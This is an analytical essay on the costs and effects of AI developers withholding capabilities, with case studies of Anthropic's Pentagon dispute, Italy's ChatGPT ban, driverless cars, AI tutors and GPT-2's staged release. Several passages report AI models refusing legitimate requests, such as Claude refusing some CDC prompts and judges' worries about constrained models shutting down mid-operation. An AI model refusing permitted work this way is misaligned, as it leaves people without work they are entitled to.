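In 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon its model, Claude, without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's terms for this work as looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous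 warfare.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be, an objection that a better model could make obsolete. His objection to surveillance gets stronger as models improve. He argued that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. A model could, for example, combine scattered facts about millions of people into a record of each person's life.

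On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth formally applied the label on March 3.

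One of the two laws Hegseth used defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

The Pentagon's explanation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a later statement to the court, he said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei had already confirmed the company did not object.

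### Two courts disagree

Because Hegseth had relied on two laws, Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and on August 27 ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on not trusting Anthropic. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about their draft contract on March 4, the day after Hegseth applied the label, saying "we are very close here". Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

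In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the other law while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's comparison of a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

On September 25 the court upheld the label by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the label reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

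Katsas's worry is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic has no off switch, because training can lead a model to refuse a request. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, and a rival's model could also refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, but that description applied to every supplier's technology.

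Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

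It is hard to say how much the refusal has cost Anthropic. The company claims the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News. In the San Francisco case, it gave only a forecast. If all the government's measures stood, Anthropic expected to lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers, and "multiple billions of dollars" of its total revenue for 2026. Lin blocked the measures before her within a month.

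The losses her ruling describes are smaller. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it. The September ruling could increase the damage. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

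### Should a company overrule an elected government?

Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in a post that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If surveillance law is out of date, as Amodei believes, changing it is Congress's job.

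But a supplier that declines to sell something does not overrule anyone, because the government can buy from another company, build the system itself or ask Congress for a law that compels the supplier. Thayer (2026), who criticises Lin's ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, still accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on.

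That objection is reasonable, but it only partly applies to Anthropic. The two limits were in Anthropic's terms from the start, and the Pentagon had accepted them. They were also only promises in a contract, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or stop a forbidden use. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Anthropic's position was weakest on the exceptions that Michael said it had offered by telephone. Commanders can plan around a fixed limit because they know in advance what they cannot do with a model. If they must ask the company for permission during an operation, its unelected executives have a role in military decisions. A company that wants to set limits on a government customer should therefore make them few and clear, and avoid deciding individual cases.

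The democratic objection would also be stronger if every capable supplier set the same limits, because a few companies could then decide what the military may do with AI, even against the wishes of Congress. That was not the situation in February, when Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns.

### Does refusing only move the work elsewhere?

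Hegseth's remark also suggests that Anthropic's refusal prevented little. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The replaceability argument applies here too, because if another model performs the same surveillance, the people being watched are no better off.

A refusal can still influence the terms that rivals accept. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful purposes but said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater". If he was right, the dispute did more to change OpenAI's statements than to restrict the Pentagon.

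Replacement by another model matters less to a developer that, like George the chemist, objects to the purpose itself. It matters more to Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons, which is about accidents. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with an equally unreliable model, the accidents will happen anyway, and a less reliable model will cause more of them.

The government's response may also discourage other companies from refusing. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. A supplier that shares Anthropic's doubts may now keep quiet because it could lose its other government customers as well as the contract in question.

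## What is lost while a capability is withheld?

The earlier calculations took the benefit of a release, B, as given. In the example, the software model saved engineers $300 million of work a month. The benefit of a real withheld model is hard to measure because nobody outside the company has used it. The best evidence comes from similar situations, such as a service that disappeared for a month or a trial in which only half the classes got an AI tutor.

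### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data. The service returned on April 28. Hardly anyone had expected the ban, and it had nothing to do with how useful ChatGPT was. People in neighbouring countries kept their access, so economists could compare outcomes in Italy with those elsewhere.

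Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, the daily chance that an Italian user who listed an employer or other organisation would publish a new version of their software fell by about half, from about 2.4% to 1.2%. Broader measures of these users' output showed no clear change, and the effect on releases soon disappeared.

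Meanwhile, Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers probably lost time getting around the ban.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced their first version with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reaches a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used broader measures of output. They found no significant effect on the output of Italian users as a whole. Less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without it, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced users resolved fewer bug reports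 and similar requests, but the evidence for this is weaker.

Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had trouble spotting ChatGPT's mistakes. They cite an experiment in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted people.

The second study covers only four working days of the ban. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that completes code, and some used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. The study therefore measures the effect of briefly losing one tool while a close substitute was available. AI models have also become much better at programming since 2023, so programmers could lose far more from a similar ban today.

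Investors seemed to take the ban more seriously. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 Italian companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. Italian companies in information and professional services, where ChatGPT could help with the most tasks, lost about 9% of their value relative to their matches. Small and young companies also did about 7% worse than large and old ones. But the Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly. The ban may have helped some companies at the expense of others, for example by protecting large firms from small rivals that had started using ChatGPT.

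A month without ChatGPT can't by itself explain a 9% loss. If a company is worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing a month's profit would lower its value by only about 0.4%. Investors must have expected longer restrictions or reacted to something else. The exposed companies' shares did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors were still worried about regulation. If so, much of the loss came from uncertainty about future rules.

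The published version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract no longer mentions the 9% loss. During the ban, analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu criticises the Italian regulator for acting without a cost-benefit analysis or public consultation. The criticism is fair, but the ban's cost would have been hard to estimate beforehand. Even with data from the ban, the two teams' estimates range from a large loss for some companies to a small gain for inexperienced programmers.

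### Waiting for safer cars

Delaying the deployment of self-driving cars may lead to more road deaths. In 2016 the US road safety official Mark Rosekind said that 35,200 people had died on the country's roads the year before, and asked how many more would die while regulators waited for perfect cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes how RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to answer his question.

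In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared allowing self-driving cars on the road when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modeled 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how people adopt the cars and how the cars improve. Over 30 years, the early policy saved more lives under every combination of conditions they explored. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that the early policy also saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all conditions. The difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

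A rough calculation shows where such a large number could come from. If self-driving cars did a tenth of the driving and were 10% safer than people, they would prevent only about 350 of the 35,200 deaths a year. But if an early start meant that cars 90% safer than people did half the driving ten years sooner, they would prevent about 16,000 deaths a year, or 160,000 over the decade.

Most of the benefit in this example comes from the cars improving and spreading sooner, not from their small advantage at launch. The case for an early start therefore depends on engineers learning from real traffic. Gans recommended faster adoption of AI based on the same assumption. If engineers could learn as much from simulations and test tracks, much less would be lost by waiting.

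The newest data on driverless cars come from Waymo, a taxi company with the same owner as Google. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five US cities with nobody at the wheel. They had 82% fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault. Its cars have passed the 75% standard for injury crashes and the 90% standard for serious ones.

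However, Kalra and Groves counted deaths, for which there is less evidence. Americans have roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Quartz (2026) also points out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply to snowy country roads.

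Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports that Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At Waymo's latest rates, keeping them off the road for a year and having people drive those miles instead would lead to about 650 more injury crashes.

But launching a driverless car that is only slightly safer than a person could delay the arrival of a much safer one, because an early accident can set the technology back. In October 2023 a driverless car from Waymo's rival Cruise hit and dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Waymo expanded one city at a time, a form of staged release, so the record does not show that regulators should have let the cars go everywhere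 as soon as they were 10% safer.

### AI tutors and the size of the benefit

Withholding AI tutors might also deprive students of effective, affordable help. Oreopoulos and Low (2026) note in *One Click Away* that human tutoring programmes raise test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, enough to move an average student past about 12% of the class, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student each year. An AI tutor that did as well for a few dollars would be extremely valuable, but whether real ones do depends on how schools use them.

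| Where | What students received | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of maths lessons with Google's Gemini, led by teachers | +0.26 |
| Tennessee | Maths practice on Khan Academy with an AI tutor | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| University of Maryland | An AI assistant for their course, for one semester | −0.37 |
| 19 universities | AI tools that their own instructors designed | +0.32 |

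Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes spent some of their maths lessons working in pairs with Gemini. The teacher introduced each topic, led a discussion afterwards and summed up. The average gain was equivalent to more than a year of normal progress in poorer countries. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Students who were already good at maths gained more.

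The trial in Tennessee lasted two school years and involved 18 middle schools. Students who needed extra help with maths practised on Khan Academy, an educational website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Their gains resembled those of students who use the website without AI. Most students in the trial hardly used the tutor. In the second year, the typical student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and those who did write mostly sent short answers or clicked on suggested questions. Switching off Khanmigo while keeping the rest of the website might have reduced these students' gains very little.

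An AI assistant appears to have lowered students' final grades at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students and 30 instructors, half of whom added the assistant to their courses. Among classes taking the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with the assistant. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations, with weaker evidence.

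Students with the assistant also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and other course activities. Almost three-quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 11% were for practice or help preparing for a test. The losses were more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university. A more capable assistant might not fix this, because students could hand over even more of their work to it.

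The university had built the assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 of its students. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost asked Liu to test it first. Delaying the wider release probably benefited those students, and the trial gave the university a reason to change the assistant before offering it to everyone.

But AI can also help university students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured results mostly with supervised paper exams. Students in classes with instructor-designed AI tools gained 0.32 standard deviations.

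The trials differ in too many ways to show exactly why some tutors worked. The comparison groups also mattered, because many pupils in Tennessee without Khanmigo used other maths software, while those in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that predictions about AI tutoring should be based on how students actually use it. A developer estimating B should do the same, because a model that can teach well may not help anyone learn.

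### Why these costs are easy to overlook

Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. This implies that the cars had about 185 such crashes. The people hurt in those crashes could tell a reporter or a court what happened. Nobody can identify the people who would have been hurt in the other 841, including those people themselves.

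The same problem arises when a city keeps driverless cars out. Someone injured by a human driver there will blame the driver, not the official who refused the permit. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar difference between identified lives and statistical ones. People will give generously to save a particular sick child, but few will notice if a lower hospital budget slightly increases preventable deaths.

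An official who wants to avoid blame has a reason to be too cautious. If a model they approved helps someone commit a crime, there may be an inquiry, but if they block a model that would have helped to find a treatment, patients will keep dying of the disease and no inquiry will follow.

AI companies have a stronger incentive to notice the cost of withholding because they lose sales, but they see only part of it. The company behind the software model would notice the $60 million a month it failed to earn, but the other $240 million of benefit would be lost by businesses that might never hear of the model.

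### The two mistakes in drug approval

Medicine has a longer record of this problem. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, thousands of children around the world were born with severe deformities because their mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug. In 1962, Congress tightened the rules further by requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, as well as that it was safe.

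In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new rule had done more harm than good. He estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without much reducing the proportion that were ineffective. He calculated that patients lost about as much as they would from a 5–10% tax on medicines. Critics replied that the number of new drugs was already falling before 1962 and also fell in other countries, so the law could not be responsible for the whole decline. Peltzman's figures are uncertain, but he made economists pay attention to the drugs that never reached patients.

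A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. With a trial of a given size, making one mistake less likely makes the other more likely. Suppose 1,000 useless drugs and 1,000 effective ones go through trials. Under a strict standard, the regulator approves 25 of the useless drugs and rejects 100 of the effective ones. Under a looser standard, it approves 100 useless drugs but rejects only 25 effective ones.

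Each useless drug that the regulator approves leads to 100 deaths, from side effects and from patients missing better treatment. Rejecting an effective drug leads to 1,000 deaths if the drug treats a deadly cancer, but only 10 if it treats a mild disease.

| Standard | Lives lost, deadly cancer | Lives lost, mild disease |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 102,500 | 3,500 |
| Looser | 35,000 | 10,250 |

"Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?", a 2019 paper by Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat in the *Journal of Econometrics*, calculates how strict the standard for approving drugs should be for different diseases. Under the usual standard, an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of being approved. The paper calculates that the best figure is around 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, and just over 1% for prostate cancer, which kills a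 much smaller share of patients. A regulator that uses one standard for every disease can therefore be too cautious about some drugs and not cautious enough about others.

A developer could use the same approach for AI. If two tools carried the same risk, it could accept weaker evidence of safety for one that meets an urgent need than for one that makes better holiday videos. It should demand stronger evidence if a mistake could be catastrophic. Withholding every model until it passes the same safety test would ignore both how much the model is needed and how much harm it could do.

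But AI models differ from drugs in important ways. A drug mostly affects the patient who chooses to take it, whereas a criminal can use a model to harm people who never agreed to the risk. A drug trial measures the effect on a particular disease, but a general model has thousands of uses, and no single result sums up its value.

The regulator's mistakes also tend to average out over many drugs, so it can aim for the lowest total loss. But if releasing one AI model could cause a disaster on the scale of a pandemic, good decisions about the next hundred models might not make up for it. A regulator can also stop sales of a bad drug, but a developer can't recall open weights.

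Withholding an AI model also tends to do less harm than withholding a drug. A patient with pancreatic cancer may have no other treatment, but people who can't use the newest model can usually use a slightly older one, so they lose only the improvement between the two. The exception is when the new model does something no older one can, because people then lose the whole benefit.

### Who bears the cost?

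The people who most need a withheld capability may not be the ones the developer is worried about. For example, security teams and attackers both need tools that find software flaws. In the August 2025 final of an AI security contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average, which many small software projects could afford.

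Withholding a better tool hurts defenders more when attackers already have something similar. Restricted access can help, but it favours defenders the developer already knows. When Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations in 2026, other defenders had to wait. A developer may easily overlook the volunteers who maintain a small piece of software, even if hospitals and banks rely on their work.

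Smaller firms are at a disadvantage for a similar reason. A vetting process that takes $20,000 of staff time costs $20 per programmer at a company with 1,000 programmers, but $5,000 per programmer at a company with four. Small firms may also have more to gain from AI because they can't afford specialists. Bertomeu and colleagues use this to explain why the Italian ban hurt small companies' shares more, although the 2025 abstract doesn't repeat that finding. A developer could reduce the disadvantage by paying for the vetting itself or by accepting approval from a trade association.

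Companies that follow the rules can lose more than those that break them. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs on their computers, so during the Italian ban an employee might have had access to ChatGPT at home but not at work. A ban that is easy to get round may do little to stop misuse while still hurting careful companies.

Outside researchers lose the chance to check what a developer says about its model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would shut off Codex, a model for writing code. About a hundred academic papers had used it, and other researchers would have been unable to repeat the experiments. OpenAI kept Codex available to researchers after they complained. Withdrawing a model for safety reasons would have the same effect on research, although OpenAI was not responding to a danger in this case.

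In an independent trial, Oreopoulos and Low found that students mostly ignored Khanmigo, which they could learn only because schools were using it. Before their trial, few AI tutors had been used widely enough, for long enough, to study. Withholding a capability can therefore hide its weaknesses as well as its benefits, unless the developer gives outsiders access for testing. In September, Anthropic agreed to give outside evaluators access, which partly solves this problem but doesn't help researchers the company hasn't chosen.

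Poorer countries may have the most to lose when AI tutors are withheld because they have fewer alternatives. In Sierra Leone, fewer than two-thirds of children finish junior secondary school. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier trial in Ghana in which students who used an AI maths tutor on WhatsApp twice a week gained about 0.36 standard deviations. The students in Tennessee already had extra help in small classes and other software to practise with.

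To benefit from a released model, the poorest students also need devices, electricity and teachers who know how to use it. In Google's trial, each pair of students shared a tablet or computer, and all the teachers received five to six hours of training. Google suspects that weak reading and digital skills limit what struggling students gain. But the schools could try Gemini only because Google had made it available there. A company that sells a model only to vetted customers may not bother to vet schools in a country where it expects to earn little.

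## What happened after developers withheld systems between 2019 and 2025?

Between 2019 and 2025, several developers held back AI systems because they feared people would misuse them. In most cases the developer or someone else later made the same capability available, so we can compare the fears with what followed. GPT-2 is the best-documented case, because OpenAI published its reasoning at each stage and a researcher later interviewed many of the people involved.

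### What OpenAI feared from GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote a plausible news report that quoted an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. Earlier models rarely stayed coherent for so long, but GPT-2 was still unreliable. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar topics such as Brexit, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

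OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four possible misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, and spam or phishing. OpenAI published a technical paper and a version about 8% of the full size, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

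The worry had grown during 2018 as OpenAI's staff tested the model. A senior employee told Shevlane that colleagues had warned against releasing it before the US midterm elections that November (*Artefacts of Intelligence*). The decision to withhold it was also partly symbolic, because OpenAI expected later models to be more dangerous and wanted researchers to get used to withholding systems before it became important.

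### Nine months of staged release

In May, OpenAI announced that it would release larger versions in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Why OpenAI thought it acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | It was much weaker than the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | Little sign of misuse, and more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
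| November | 1.5 billion | Still no strong evidence of misuse, and people found its text only slightly more credible |

Four groups of outside researchers studied the larger versions of GPT-2 before OpenAI released them to the public. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories that GPT-2 had written. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Credibility rose much less between the last two versions than between the first two, which made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

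Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and found that it could then produce consistent propaganda for each ideology. Their work showed that extremists could misuse the model, but not that any had.

OpenAI's policy staff looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation and hate campaigns. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) divided potential attackers into amateurs, people with moderate programming skills, and well-funded groups such as those working for governments. Amateurs did discuss misusing GPT-2 after the announcement, but they seemed to know little about machine learning, and these discussions had declined by mid-May. The staff found nobody writing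 code to use GPT-2 for spam or phishing.

They could not observe the well-funded groups, which had the most means and motive to misuse the model, and they knew that several governments had experimented with it. The search therefore provides fairly good evidence about amateurs but almost none about states.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. If a website had a million posts, 10,000 of them from GPT-2, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts but wrongly flag 49,500 posts by people. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 99.9%, the detector would wrongly flag only 990 posts.

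### How soon others built the same thing

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that replicating the model would cost another organisation about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. His cost estimate was nearly right, but just over six months passed before anyone could freely download a model of similar size and quality.

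In late May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model specialised in writing fake news. They kept the largest version off the internet but gave it to researchers who asked by email. The lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he checked applicants by searching for their names on Google.

In June, an undergraduate in Germany, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his model. Google had given him computing time worth about $43,000. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, explained the possible misuses to him in a call, but Leahy still leaned towards publishing. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligence, then told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that developers of more dangerous systems would need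 a norm that let them take their time. Leahy agreed and kept the model private. It turned out to be much worse than GPT-2, and in *Addendum* (Leahy, 2019) he doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish a full-sized copy of GPT-2 on August 22. They had no previous experience with language models, and Google again supplied the computing time. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the training cost at about $50,000. They argued that so many people could do the same that withholding GPT-2 gave little protection, and that researchers needed such models to detect machine-written text. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model, CTRL, which was easier to steer towards a chosen subject or style.

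Other companies followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs kept their larger models private until OpenAI released its own, and NVIDIA published the code for an even larger model but not the weights. Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success that delayed malicious users' access by about four to seven months. Companies were easier to coordinate than universities because they had managers who could block a release and press officers who worried about bad publicity. But one group that disagreed was enough to end the delay, an example of the unilateralist's curse.

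OpenAI might have gained more time by sharing GPT-2 with more researchers. The Grover team had asked for access but found the terms too restrictive for its planned research, so it built its own model. The Brown students had also initially wanted to study GPT-2. Wider sharing would have made a leak more likely, but it would have removed one reason to build copies.

### Was it publicity?

Many researchers thought OpenAI was trying to attract attention, and Packt Hub reprinted some of their posts. The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar accused the company of hyping the model, spreading fear and preventing others from reproducing the work. Mark Riedl called the decision "a win-win-win for OpenAI" because the company could inflate the importance of good research, stop anyone from checking it and talk about saving the world. Critics also noted that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an existing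 model.

Howard replied that a model can have large effects on society without containing a new scientific idea, and that showing something is possible is often the most important step. He did not conclude that OpenAI was right to withhold the model, because releasing it would make misuse happen sooner but withholding it would leave people with fewer defences and less understanding of the danger. A state planning to influence an election could easily spend $100,000 on its own copy, but a small research group could not.

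Shevlane points out that any company in this position will look boastful, because the new ability that makes a model risky also makes it impressive. The attention OpenAI received is therefore weak evidence about its motives. A stunt would not have required nine months of monitoring and contracts with four research groups, and OpenAI had written in its charter almost a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce what it published. But OpenAI could have been sincerely concerned and also wanted publicity, and it was recruiting too, since the announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs.

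A better criticism is that OpenAI had little evidence for some of its fears. Clark, who had left to help found Anthropic, conceded this in a 2024 newsletter, *Import AI 375*. OpenAI had supported its concern about fake news with a study, but it had not tested whether GPT-2 would help people impersonate others.

### GPT-2 in hindsight

Clark finds that all four of the misuses OpenAI listed eventually happened, but mostly with far better systems that came out much later. By 2024, these misuses also seemed less serious than he had expected. The most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was filling the web with low-quality text to make money. He thinks OpenAI went wrong partly by imagining what an organisation as skilled as itself could do with GPT-2. Most people who misuse a technology do so only once it has a very simple interface, which GPT-2 did not have.

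Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies of it, because researchers wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's account supports this, since the mystery around the model was part of what attracted him. But Google had commercial reasons to help people train large models on its chips, so some copies would probably have appeared anyway.

The delay could not have lasted long in any case. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that by January 2026 anyone could train a slightly better model in three hours for about $73. When the cost of a capability falls 600-fold in seven years, people who would never have agreed to withhold it can soon afford to build it.

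According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, most of the industry responded to GPT-2 by adding safeguards and releasing its models rather than withholding them. Anthropic returned to the older approach in 2026 when it restricted Mythos Preview.

### Eight later cases

GPT-2 was not the only system that developers held back in these years. The table gives the main later cases.

| System | What the developer feared | What it held back | Equivalent elsewhere | What followed |
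|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Meena and LaMDA chatbots, from 2020 | Unsafe or biased answers | Public access | A rival to Meena in three months; ChatGPT in November 2022 | Google opened Bard in March 2023 |
| Anthropic's Claude, 2022 | Speeding up AI development | Public access | ChatGPT, about half a year later | Release in March 2023 |
| Meta's Voicebox, June 2023 | Misuse of cloned voices | Model and code | Already on sale | Criminals and pranksters used other tools |
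| OpenAI's Voice Engine, March 2024 | Impersonation, especially in an election year | Access for all but a few partners | Already on sale | Cloning for approved customers |
| Microsoft's VALL-E 2, June 2024 | Impersonation and fooling voice-based identity checks | Model and any product | Already on sale | Similar models became free to download |
| Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | Biological misuse, alongside commercial concerns | Code and weights | Three to four months | Code and academic access in November 2024 |
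| OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | Mass persuasion | Access through the API | A weaker copy within days | API access in June 2025 |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Risks that nobody could reverse | The weights, for less than a month | Strong open models already existed | Release on August 5, 2025 |

### Voice cloning

Voicebox could imitate a voice from two seconds of recording, VALL-E 2 from three and Voice Engine from fifteen. The technology has good uses. Doctors working with OpenAI used Voice Engine to recreate a young patient's voice from a video she had made for school, after she lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour.

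But by the time Meta announced Voicebox, the startup ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning. Within days of the service's launch in January 2023, users of the forum 4chan were making fake recordings of celebrities saying hateful things. A year later, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. A magician had made the recording with ElevenLabs' software in under 20 minutes, for about a dollar.

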